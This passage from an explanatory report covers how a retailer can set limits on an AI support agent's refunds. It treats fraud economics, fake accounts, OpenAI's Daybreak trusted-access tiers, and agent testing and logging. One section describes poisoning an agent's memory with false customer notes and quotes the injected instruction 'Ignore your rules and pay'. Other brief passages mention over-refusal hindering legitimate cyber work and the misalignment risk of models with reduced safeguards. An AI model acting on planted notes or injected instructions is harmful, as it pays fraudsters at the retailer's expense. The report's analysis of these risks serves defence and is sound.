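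Theory doesn't establish where on the ladder cheats are most likely to be, either. In one part of Huang and colleagues' model, people just below the threshold make an honest effort and those further away cheat. But in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold prefer manipulation, which is easier but may fail, to improvement, which is harder but certain to work. The retailer would have to check its own accounts to find out which pattern fits.

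### One person, many accounts

All of this assumes that the retailer knows which accounts belong to whom. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why that is difficult. In a *Sybil attack*, one participant presents several identities to a system that treats them as separate. The paper discusses peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of data on several computers for safety. If all the copies go to one attacker under different names, the extra copies add no safety.

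He considers a network with no central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant, and proves four results:

1. If newcomers must prove that they have some resource, such as computing power, an attacker with ρ times the minimum can pass as ρ participants.
2. If the system doesn't test all identities at the same time, an attacker can create as many as he likes, because he can reuse the same resource for each test.
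3. If existing identities can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of false ones.
4. If participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities through vouching.

The negative results are stronger because the model's assumptions favor the defender: every message arrives and nobody can block the network. Douceur concludes that only an authority can prevent the attack in a large system, because without one you have to assume that participants have nearly equal resources and that they all test each other at once.

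The retailer is a central organisation, but it isn't an authority in this sense, because issuing an account doesn't establish who is behind it. The second result applies to it directly. If it asks new customers to confirm a phone number but lets them reuse one, a single phone is enough for any number of accounts. The third would apply if established customers could vouch for newcomers, since a fraudster with a few established accounts could vouch for all his others.

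The exposure cap has the same weakness. It limits each account to $500, so a person with ten new accounts can get $5,000 in 30 days without exceeding any claim limit or account cap.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask how a community should treat newcomers when anyone can drop a bad reputation by changing names. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Everyone can see a name's history, but not whether a new name belongs to a new person.

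If names were permanent, players could trust everyone except recent cheats, and almost everyone would cooperate. With free new names, a player can cheat, return as a newcomer and be trusted again. In the model, the community can prevent this by having veterans sometimes cheat newcomers. A veteran then has a reason to keep his good name, because under a new one he would risk being cheated as a newcomer again.

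This is unfair to genuine newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better. The most that players can achieve on average is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

per round. If a tenth of the players leave each time, this is 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The proof applies to large populations in which α is below 0.3 and players occasionally cheat by accident. Without such accidents, the community could trust all newcomers until the first time anybody cheated, but in a large population a mistake happens almost every round.

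This is a good argument for giving new accounts a lower limit. It also suggests that the retailer's dues are too low to keep a self-interested long-time customer honest, since he could gain $1,000 from one false claim and replace his account for $120.

The theory is less informative about accounts built to defraud the retailer. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave. They note that players who could choose when to leave might cheat just before they went, which is what a fraudster does after building up an account.

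An entry fee can replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep poorer people out. Friedman and Resnick also propose "once-in-a-lifetime" names. An intermediary would give each person one name for each community, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. Honest people would choose these names to show that they couldn't start again under a new one. The intermediary would still have to confirm that each applicant was a different person, so the scheme needs the kind of authority that Douceur describes.

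### Fraud rates in 2025 and 2026

Several surveys estimate how common refund and returns fraud is, though they measure different things. In the *2025 Retail Returns Landscape*, a report by the US National Retail Federation and the returns company Happy Returns, retailers that track fraud estimate that 9 per cent of returns are fraudulent. This figure excludes *wardrobing* (wearing clothes and then returning them) and ordering several sizes to try on. Of these retailers, 71 per cent had seen an increase in customers overstating how many items were in a return, and 65 per cent had seen an increase in customers sending back an empty box.

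Headlines can make such figures seem more certain than they are. Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026) reports on data from the returns management company ReBound Returns. Singsit (2026), in *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*, describes the same £29 million as "potentially fraudulent returns" over 11 months. Some of those returns may turn out to be honest, so the full amount isn't a confirmed loss.

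False reports of missing parcels, like the one the retailer fears from its newcomer, seem to be common. ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* describes a May and June 2026 survey commissioned by the e-commerce company Loop, in which 62 per cent of 200 retail decision-makers named false claims about damaged or missing products among the most common kinds of fraud they encounter.

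The Loop survey also has some evidence of relabelling. Of the consumers surveyed, 44 per cent admitted they had given a reason for a return that wasn't completely accurate, and 31 per cent admitted they had sent back a different item. An inaccurate reason may be trivial, such as "doesn't fit" for a shirt the customer disliked. It becomes a problem when the reason determines who pays for the return or whether anyone inspects it.

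The NRF reports that 85 per cent of merchants use AI or machine learning against returns fraud, but in the Loop survey only 19 per cent use it to identify suspicious returns. The samples and questions differed, but a gap this large is a reason to be careful with all these percentages. Only 45 per cent of retailers in the NRF survey thought such tools were truly effective on their own at preventing fraud.

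Retailers' suspicions seem to have some basis. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 highlights gap in friendly fraud estimates* mentions a British Retail Consortium report on banks that checked cases of suspected customer fraud. In 83 per cent of them, the banks either confirmed evidence of fraud or found enough to justify investigating further. The figure can't serve as an estimate of p because it combines the two outcomes and covers only cases that already looked suspicious.

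The same article describes how a customer may be paid twice by disputing a card payment while the shop is already processing a refund. The retailer's exposure cap counts only refunds and reshipped goods, so it would not count the payment from the dispute.

The best official figures on stolen accounts come from banking. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a warning issued that November, counts more than 5,100 complaints since January about criminals breaking into bank, payroll or health savings accounts, with losses of over $262 million. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives the FBI's full-year total as $359.7 million. The losses in the November warning average roughly $51,000 per complaint, so they are weak evidence of what a thief could get from a shop account with a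 $1,000 limit.

Evidence about deceiving support agents is more indirect. PYMNTS's *Retailers Report 69% Increase in Phone Scams as Shoplifting Dips* (2026) covers research by the NRF, but a phone scam might target a cashier as easily as a support line. The figures on missing parcels don't separate claims made to an AI agent from those made to a person. An agent might be easier to fool because a fraudster can freely try many stories on it, or harder because it checks the delivery record every time.

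### Planted records and memories

Planting a false signal requires access to something the retailer trusts, and employees already have that access. In the survey behind The Paypers' article, which had more than 250 responses from merchants, nearly a quarter of respondents reported fraud or collusion by their own staff, but fewer than four in ten said they actively monitored the risk. An employee who can edit customer files could mark a friend's new account as established, and the policy engine would then apply the wrong limit even though it was working correctly.

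An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also be given false ones. Shi and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop in which the result of each action becomes part of the information used for the next. If the newcomer tells the retailer's agent that a manager has promised him priority treatment, and the agent saves this in its notes, it may later treat the promise as something the retailer already knows, with no record that the claim came from him. Where several agents work together, one agent's false note can also spread to the others.

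In the SEAgent tests, instructions hidden in a reference database got past an older defence about half the time once they reached the agent's planning component. A false fact such as "customer since 2019" may be even harder to detect, because it looks like any other entry in a customer's file, whereas "Ignore your rules and pay" looks suspicious. The retailer therefore can't use the SEAgent result to estimate how often a false note would get past its own checks.

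None of this evidence is specific to contextual autonomy, so it doesn't show whether a higher limit leads people to build, steal or fake the history that earns it. The surveys count fraud by type, the FBI counts stolen bank accounts, and the SEAgent tests measure hidden instructions. A retailer could test this by raising limits for a random half of its established accounts and comparing the share of wrongful claims in the two halves, although fraudsters who didn't know about the higher limits wouldn't respond to them. The rise from 0.5 to 3 per cent used above illustrates what such a response would cost and is not an estimate of its size.

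## Making context signals harder to exploit

Even without the results of such an experiment, the retailer can set its limits so that faking a good record earns a fraudster nothing extra, however many fraudsters there are. It first has to decide which signals may raise a limit.

### Ranking signals by provenance

The most reliable signals are facts that the retailer's own systems recorded. Facts confirmed by a third party are less reliable, and statements in the conversation are the least reliable.

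| Source of the signal | Example | Who could falsify it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own systems | Paid orders, the date an account opened | Staff with write access | Raise or lower the limit |
| A third party, contacted directly | A courier's delivery scan | The third party, or someone who deceives it | Lower the limit, or raise it by a fixed amount |
| The conversation | "I've shopped here for years" | The customer | Lower the limit or trigger a check |

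A signal's rank also depends on how it reached the policy engine. A delivery scan that the retailer fetches from the courier is third-party evidence, but a screenshot of that scan sent by the customer is only a statement, because the customer could have edited it. A note that the agent wrote after a chat is also a statement, even though the retailer stores it in its own database. Conseca makes a similar distinction by showing only trusted context to the model that writes its policies.

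Good provenance shows that a fact about a customer is true, but the fact may still not be evidence of honesty. A fraudster who can't fake a history of paid orders by typing a message can still build one by placing real orders. He can also pay for express delivery to get the $500 limit for urgent orders, although the exposure cap still restricts him to $500 in 30 days.

As a working rule, a requester's statements in the conversation may lower the agent's autonomy or trigger a check, but may not raise its autonomy. Statements are easy to make, so everyone who wanted a higher limit would make whichever statement led to one. People seldom lie to get a lower limit, so the agent can freeze payouts without asking for proof when a customer reports a stolen password.

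The retailer can still use a customer's statement to find better evidence. Suppose the newcomer says he shopped there for years under an old email address. The agent can't raise his limit on his word alone, but it can send a confirmation link to the old address. If he opens it, the retailer can connect the two accounts and set his limit based on the orders in its database.

### Making a good record unprofitable to fake

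Under the earlier limits, a fraudster could make far more from an account he had built up than from a throwaway one. The retailer can remove this advantage by letting an established account exceed the $200 base only by the profit it has brought in:

limit = $200 + profit from the account's completed orders

If an account has brought in $90, its limit is $290. The lowest limit still applies, so even a very profitable customer can't exceed the $1,000 ceiling without review.

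The retailer's cap on unreviewed exposure has to follow the same rule, because under the old cap of $2,000 a fraudster could make several claims of $290. The cap for this account should be the newcomers' $500 plus the $90, or $590 in any 30 days. The $90 also has to be a balance that the customer can use up. Otherwise he could collect it again every month.

To calculate the exposure, the retailer adds up everything the account has received without review in the past 30 days, including refunds, reshipped goods valued at full price and any money the customer got back by disputing a card payment. Suppose the customer claims $290, then $200, then $150. The agent pays the $290, which uses up the $90 and returns the limit to $200. It also pays the $200. That leaves $100 under the cap, so the $150 claim goes to a reviewer.

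With the same invented costs as before, a fraudster can now make:

| Account | Cost to the fraudster | Profit from one claim | Profit from the whole 30-day cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway | $5 | $195 | $495 |
| Built up | $120 | $170 | $470 |
| Stolen | $40 | $250 | $550 |

Building up an account no longer pays. It costs the fraudster $115 more than opening a throwaway one and raises his limit by only $90, so he ends up $25 worse off. In general, if his orders cost him *k* and bring the retailer a profit of *π*, building up changes his earnings by

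π − k

He therefore gains nothing whenever his cost is at least the retailer's profit. This condition is useful because it doesn't depend on p, the share of wrongful claims, which is the figure that fraudsters can change.

His cost will usually be at least that high if he has no use for the goods. Suppose the orders came to $300 in total, the retailer spent $210 on supplying them, and the fraudster resells the goods for $185. The retailer makes $90 and he loses $115. Both figures start from the same $300, so his loss is larger whenever he resells the goods for less than they cost the retailer. A product in short supply might be an exception. The retailer should also count its profit after discounts, delivery and payment fees, because a generous voucher lowers the fraudster's cost too.

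The argument doesn't apply to a customer who wanted the goods anyway and later turns dishonest. His orders cost him nothing extra, so he gains the full $90. But the retailer has already earned that $90 from him, so it is no worse off than if a throwaway account had taken $200.

This protection can delay honest customers' claims. If the established customer who claimed $900 has brought in only $90 of profit, her claim now goes to a reviewer, although the review costs more than it saves. She has to wait because other people might imitate her. Customers with longer records are less affected. At the same average profit of $9 an order, the six-year customer's 80 orders give her a limit of $920.

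### Stolen accounts

A thief still earns $250 from a stolen account, because he benefits from orders that someone else paid for. The best customers' accounts are the most attractive to thieves. A thief who got into the six-year customer's account would gain $880 from her $920 limit.

The retailer could require step-up verification when a claim follows a change of device, password or delivery address, as it already does for a change of payout details. If a share *s* of thieves can pass the check, a thief with an ordinary established account can expect to make 290*s* − 40 dollars. This is less than the $195 from a throwaway account if *s* is below 81 per cent, so stopping one thief in five is enough to make the established account less profitable than a throwaway one. For the account with the $920 limit, the check would have to stop about three in four.

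The retailer should send the code to a phone number or email address that was on file before the change, since a thief may have entered his own. This check is much less useful against bought accounts, because the seller can pass on the code. To cover both cases, the retailer can return the account to the newcomers' limits for 30 days after the change. A stolen or bought account then yields $160 from one claim, and the retailer doesn't have to work out who is using it. A patient thief can wait out the 30 days, but the real owner may notice the new-login alert in the meantime and report it, which someone who sold the account won't do.

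People who have bought a new phone or moved house have to pass an extra check, and for a month their larger claims go to a reviewer. Some honest customers will fail the check, for instance because they no longer have the old phone number, and staff will have to help them.

### Linked accounts and delays

Since one person can open many accounts, the retailer also needs totals across accounts that seem to belong together. A fraudster could make $4,950 in 30 days from ten separate new accounts. If the retailer recognises that the accounts share a card and a device, and applies one $500 cap to all of them, he makes $450. He can avoid this by using a different card, device and address for each account, but that takes time and money.

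Linking also affects people who share things innocently. Ten students in one residence may share a delivery address and internet connection, and three of them may lose a parcel in the same week. The retailer could require at least two links, ignore addresses with many residents, and do nothing harsher in response to a link than send the claim to a reviewer. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a ChatGPT user who complained on Reddit that OpenAI had blocked his account over a supposed link to a closed one, then rejected his appeal within about an hour. Nobody has verified the complaint, but a customer in that position would struggle to prove that no link exists.

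The retailer should count an order's profit toward a higher limit only when the customer can no longer return the goods or dispute the payment. If the $90 counted immediately, a fraudster could place ten orders, make his false claim, and then return the goods for a refund. He could also pay with stolen cards, whose owners would later reverse the payments. The delay does little to stop a fraudster who is willing to wait, since it only ties up his $120 for longer. It also delays higher limits for honest customers who have just started to shop there regularly.

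### Notes, memory and random checks

The retailer can guard against planted signals by separating the people and programs that write a record from those that benefit from it. The policy engine already takes its facts from the ordering and payment systems, so it can ignore notes that the support agent writes. An employee who approves refunds shouldn't be able to mark an account as established, and any manual correction should need a second employee and leave a log entry.

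The agent's memory needs similar treatment. If the newcomer mentions a manager's promise, the agent should store it as "customer said this on 3 May" and keep that label whenever it rereads the note. It also shouldn't load notes from one customer's conversations into another's. These precautions slow down honest corrections, such as merging a customer's two accounts after she marries, and they don't stop two employees from colluding.

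Random review catches some of the false claims that stay just below a limit. Suppose reviewers check one in ten of the $200 claims that the agent would otherwise have paid, and catch three quarters of the false ones they check. A throwaway account's expected profit then falls only from $195 to $180, and it would still be $45 if they checked every claim. Random review is therefore a weak deterrent unless catching one false claim also leads the retailer to the fraudster's other accounts. For newcomers' claims averaging $120 (an invented figure), 100 random reviews cost $600 and prevent $360 in losses. The retailer has to judge whether what it learns is worth the other $240. The selection should also stay with the order, so that a customer can't avoid review by withdrawing a claim and resubmitting it.

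### Verifying identity instead of inferring trust

All of these measures infer from an account's behaviour whether its owner deserves trust. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, relies much more on identifying the user. It changes which cybersecurity requests a model refuses rather than which actions need a person's approval, but OpenAI still has to decide who should get a higher limit.

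OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that defenders and attackers can make the same request. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them. Restrictions based on the request alone had hindered legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the programme's April expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

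By late November 2026, OpenAI's help page listed the following tiers:

| Tier | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models, and access to specialised cyber models |

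Approval doesn't lift every restriction. A person with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces the normal safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and even a Red organisation needs separate approval for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. Like the retailer's ceilings, these restrictions depend on what could go wrong and on who is asking. Reduced refusals are also off by default, so users have to switch them on for work that needs them.

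The tiers can differ greatly in effect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all the additional freedom for the riskiest kinds of request therefore came with Red access. The test measured whether a model would respond, so it doesn't show how much harm or good the responses would do.

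#### From identity check to hardware key

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" checks carried out by the identity company Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The article distinguishes this identity proofing, which connects a real person to an account, from protecting the account at later logins. The retailer needs the same distinction, because identity proofing makes it harder for one person to open ten accounts but doesn't stop a thief from taking over an existing account.

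For that, OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical security key. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and a fake login page can't capture it. OpenAI doesn't count passkeys on a phone or in a password manager, because someone could copy or sync them. It first announced that the requirement would start on 1 September 2026, but its troubleshooting page gave existing members until 1 October.

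The same page describes safeguards against a thief who tries to get around the key. Account recovery involves a 48-hour wait. If a member switches off the extra account security or removes the last qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw access, and the member must repeat the identity check and reapply. A drop in security can therefore lower the limit, much as a new device does at the retailer.

OpenAI continues to monitor members after approving them, and also relies on use restrictions and legal attestations. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says safeguards still block verified defenders from activities such as stealing credentials and deploying malware. Monitoring is harder when OpenAI has agreed to retain none of a customer's data, or when customers use its models through another company's platform. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber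 defense* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that access to OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limitations in these cases, because the company has less direct visibility into the user and the purpose of the request.

#### What an identity check leaves out

An identity check can't establish what someone intends to do. In May, OpenAI wrote that to widen access responsibly, it would need to be more certain of who the user is, which systems they are testing and whether they have permission to test them, but a passport establishes only who the user is. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a request needn't include evidence of that permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a test attack on a live website, and nothing in the prompt shows whether the website's owner has agreed. The ordinary trusted-access model offers a defensive alternative,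 while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a local test service.

Verified identity can still deter misuse. If OpenAI bans a member, that person can't easily return under a new name, and the police would know whom to look for. The deterrent is strongest for people with a career to protect, and weaker for a foreign intelligence service that can supply its own convincing documents or an employee who thinks nobody will notice. OpenAI's posts about the programme give no figures on misuse by verified members, so it is hard to say how well the deterrent works.

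Checking the user also doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, so an agent still needs limits when its user is trusted. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It therefore encourages members to leave their coding agents in a mode that automatically reviews risky actions before they run.

#### Who is left out

Daybreak excludes people under 18, people in unsupported regions, and individuals without an eligible paid plan or a suitable security key. Anyone who can't produce acceptable identity documents presumably can't join either. Individuals can't apply for Red. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that from 20 November individuals would also lose access to Blue through OpenAI's API, which lets their own software call the models, unless they moved to a business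 account. An independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software might be as trustworthy as a bank's security team but find it harder to qualify. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* reported that the programme had thousands of individual members in May, although most of the members it names are large organisations.

Members on personal accounts also give up some privacy. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the company may use their Daybreak sessions to improve its models even if they have switched off training on their data. Security researchers objected because a session can contain unfixed flaws. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) reports that OpenAI then promised a separate opt-out and that business accounts were exempt from the start.

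Demanding a passport for a $120 refund would be excessive, because it would put off honest newcomers and the retailer would have to protect copies of their documents. A verified identity also wouldn't show whether the headphones arrived. Identity verification could be a reasonable option for the students whose accounts the retailer has wrongly linked. A student who chose it would get her own exposure cap back, but her limit for a single claim would stay the same.

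### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

A fraudster can cheaply discover a secret $200 limit, which weakens the argument that secrecy stops him from aiming just below it. If he claims $150, $190 and $250 from three throwaway accounts, the agent pays the first two at once and delays the third. He has spent $15, collected $340 and learned that the limit is between $190 and $250. Others can then read about it on a forum. Hardt and colleagues saw this weakness in relying on a secret rule.

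Secrecy works better for details that are hard to discover. If the retailer published the exact combination of device settings it uses to link accounts, fraudsters would change those settings and honest customers would gain very little. The same applies to which orders it has selected for random review. The retailer can tell customers that it links accounts and checks some claims at random without revealing these details.

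A rule is safe to publish if it would still work after every fraudster had read it. The profit-based limit is safe as long as a fraudster has to spend at least as much to build a record as the record earns him. A rule that raised the limit for accounts over a year old would not be safe, because fraudsters would open accounts and wait a year to use them.

The retailer may not want to reveal its profit on each order, but it can publish a simpler rule. For example, it could raise the limit by 20 per cent of the value of completed orders, provided that its profit on every product is at least 20 per cent of the price. The customer with $300 of orders would have a limit of $260 instead of $290. The simpler rule is stricter than necessary for most products, but customers can use it to work out their own limits.

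Openness is also fairer to honest customers. Under secret rules, people who spend time on fraud forums may understand the scheme better than someone who lost a parcel for the first time. Secrecy can also hide mistakes, such as a false link between neighbours or a signal that penalises a poor part of town. But a published rule can still be unfair. A limit based on profit gives faster refunds to people who spend more, though someone on a low income may be just as honest. The retailer can reduce this difference in speed by keeping reviews quick.

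A retailer in the EU can't count on keeping its main rules secret, because some customers may have a legal right to an explanation. A proper answer to even one complaint could expose the weakness of a scheme that works only while customers don't understand it.

Daybreak combines the two approaches. OpenAI publishes its basic requirements, and applicants can look up whether their plan, security key and identity check meet them. But approval also depends on factors less definite than the "clear, objective criteria" OpenAI said in April it wanted to use, including an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. If verification fails, support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks.

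It makes sense to withhold those details, because an impostor could use them to prepare a better attempt. But verification systems make mistakes. After OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its own system, it removed access from the affected accounts and apologised. Their owners had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The retailer can avoid putting customers in that position by letting staff see every signal behind a decision and correct the wrong ones, even if the customer receives only a general explanation.

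## Testing and monitoring the scheme, and what that costs

Every signal that can change a limit multiplies the number of situations that can go wrong. Suppose the retailer distinguishes three history tiers (new accounts, established accounts and accounts with a past chargeback), two urgency states (deadline or no deadline) and the agent's four types of action. It then has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 contexts to test.

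### How many tests are enough

The reasoning about an agent's first 50 actions applies to any number of tests. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 per cent takes 600 such tests in each context, or 14,400 in all.

Even that is optimistic. If the agent fails once in a context, the retailer needs about 950 tests there to support the same claim. Testing 24 contexts also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.5 per cent in every context, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one passed all 600 tests. For 95 per cent confidence in all 24 at once, the retailer would need about 1,230 tests in each, or nearly 30,000 in total.

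Testing will probably cost less in model fees than in writing the cases and checking the results. The stress test of Claude Code's auto mode cost about 13 cents a request, and at that rate 14,400 tests would cost around $1,800. Running one scenario 600 times only tests how the agent handles that scenario, so covering more situations requires writing more cases.

### Spending less

The retailer can save the most on testing by working out which part of the system each signal reaches. The policy engine applies the history limit, so the agent doesn't need to know a customer's tier. If the retailer keeps the tier out of the agent's prompt, it can test the agent in eight contexts instead of 24. It still has to vary urgency in those tests, because customers write about their deadlines and agents respond to what customers write.

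The engine is ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it needs tests at its boundaries instead of hundreds of repeats. Staff should write down the right answer to each in advance:

- a new account claims $199.99, $200 and $200.01
- an established account claims exactly $1,000
- a claim brings a customer exactly to the exposure cap, and another arrives in a second chat at the same moment
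- the database that holds the refund totals is down.

For the agent, the retailer can run more tests where a failure would do more harm. One possible (invented) allocation is:

| Action | Failure rate to rule out | Tests with and without a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 3% | 100 each | 200 |
| Reship goods | 1% | 300 each | 600 |
| Pay a refund | 0.5% | 600 each | 1,200 |
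| Change payout details | 0.25% | 1,200 each | 2,400 |

This comes to 4,400 tests, less than a third of the original number, with a stricter standard for payout details.

*Paired tests* help show whether a particular signal affects the result. The retailer runs the same request twice, changing one detail. Some changes should alter the result. A $300 claim from a new account should go to a reviewer after ordinary delivery, but the agent should pay it at once if the order record shows a missed express delivery. Other changes should make no difference, such as adding a sentence about a party on Saturday or a statement that the customer has shopped there for years.

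Running the same requests under both conditions takes fewer tests than using different requests for each, because the difficulty is the same on both sides. McNemar's test, the usual statistical check, uses only the pairs whose two results differ. Suppose the retailer runs 200 requests with and without a claimed deadline, and the two results match in 188 pairs. In ten of the other pairs, the agent makes a mistake only when the customer mentions the deadline, and in two, only when he doesn't. If the deadline had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4 per cent of the time, as with 12 coin tosses, so the deadline is probably causing mistakes.

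A large difference between two test results can come from the checks used to score them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 120 customer-service tasks in two set-ups. In the first, software submitted each form after the customer confirmed it, and in the second, the agent submitted the form itself. The share of runs that passed every check fell from 20.8 per cent in the first set-up to 0.8 per cent in the second, a drop far too large to be chance. But some of the checks applied only when the agent submitted forms. Without those checks, the second figure was 18.3 per cent, and the remaining difference could easily have been chance.

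Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same approach to measure robustness. They rerun tasks with reworded requests, reordered data fields or failing tools, and divide the new accuracy by the original. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* publishes such measurements for airline customer service. When requests were reworded, the top eight agents in its robustness ranking kept 84 to 98 per cent of their accuracy. The more capable agents were not always more robust. One that solved 83.1 per cent of the tasks kept 93 per cent of its accuracy, while one that solved only 44.6 per cent kept 98 per cent.

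Rabanser and colleagues also repeat each task under the same conditions. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of runs, they score its consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always or never succeeds and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A refund agent with a low score would treat two customers with identical claims differently. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The retailer should likewise count a single unreviewed change of payout details as a failed test, whatever the pass rate.

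### Testing against a written policy

The retailer can model its tests on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent being tested has a written policy and tools to read and change a database. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

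According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run on one of the 115 retail or 50 airline tasks succeeds if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. In the later τ²-bench, each task requires either a refusal or a correct change to the database, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). An agent can't do well on this mix by refusing every request or by granting every request.

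Scores on the original kind of task have risen. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 61 per cent on retail tasks and 35 per cent on airline tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, reports scores of about 85 per cent for text agents that reason before answering. Agents that talk to customers by phone do worse, though Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best result rose from 30 to 67 per cent between August 2025 and April 2026.

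The newest part of the benchmark is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 banking tasks built around 698 policy documents. On average, a task requires 18.6 of the documents and 9.5 tool calls. The best agent tested, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks. Even agents given exactly the right documents completed at most 39.7 per cent, so finding the policy was only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since recorded 51.3 per cent for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind. The retailer's policy is short, so the 85 per cent is a closer comparison than these banking scores, but the banking scores give the retailer reason to keep its policy short.

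In the original banking tests, no agent succeeded in all four attempts at more than 13.4 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with a 25.5 per cent success rate would have succeeded four times in a row on only 0.4 per cent of them. Agents evidently solved some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed most of the others. This is better for a deployer than evenly spread failures, because the agent can handle the kinds of task it solves reliably on its own and staff can handle the rest.

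These benchmarks have faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as flawed, for reasons such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected tasks after outside audits. *Lost in Simulation* also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. The retailer should therefore base some tests on anonymised messages from its own customers, including customers who turned out to be lying.

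An agent can also leave the database correct without following the required procedure. The retailer's agent might refund $120 to the right customer without opening the delivery record, and it would still pass a check of the final balance. Yu and colleagues graded the procedure separately, in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. Of 840 runs by seven models, 69.3 per cent reached the right result, but only 13.8 per cent also followed the required steps. In one example, two agents file the same dispute with a bank, but only one tells the customer that she has to confirm it in writing.

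The 13.8 per cent figure depends heavily on the grader, which was mostly a language model. On 120 runs used to develop the grader, it agreed with a human expert 88.3 per cent of the time, and the expert rejected about 30 per cent of the procedures the grader had passed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) is also strict, because a run must pass every applicable check on its result, steps, practicality and compliance with policy. For the retailer, software can check most of the steps that matter, such as whether the agent read the tracking status before proposing a refund.

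### The decision log

Tests before launch can't show how customers will behave afterwards, so the retailer also has to record what the scheme does. An entry for a claim from a nine-day-old account might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | $150 refund for a missing parcel, 4 May |
| Signals, with sources | Account opened 25 April (account database); no deadline (order record); "in transit" (courier, read at 10:12); no refunds in 30 days (payment database) |
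| Rule version | 14 |
| Limits | History $200, ceiling $1,000, exposure $500 |
| Decision | Paid without review |
| Chance of an audit | 1 in 6 |
| Outcome | Audited 11 May, no problem found |
| Later correction | 20 May: courier confirms delivery to the customer on 3 May; claim wrongful |

The log has to keep each signal as it was when the agent acted, because the source may change later. If the courier's correction overwrote "in transit", the agent would seem to have ignored proof of delivery. Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones unchanged. Yu and colleagues' software also keeps append-only records.

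With the rule version, staff can tell whether losses rose because customers changed or because the rule did. They can also run old requests through a proposed rule to see which decisions would differ, although this doesn't show how people would have behaved under it.

AWS also logs the state of the system before each action, so that staff can restore it, and the agent's reasoning. The retailer could do the same. The reasoning may help an engineer find out why the agent misread a claim, but it isn't a reliable record of why the payment went through, because the engine made that decision.

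A log like this contains a lot of personal data, so the retailer should restrict who can read it and decide when to delete old entries, while keeping them long enough to cover late disputes.

### Warning signs

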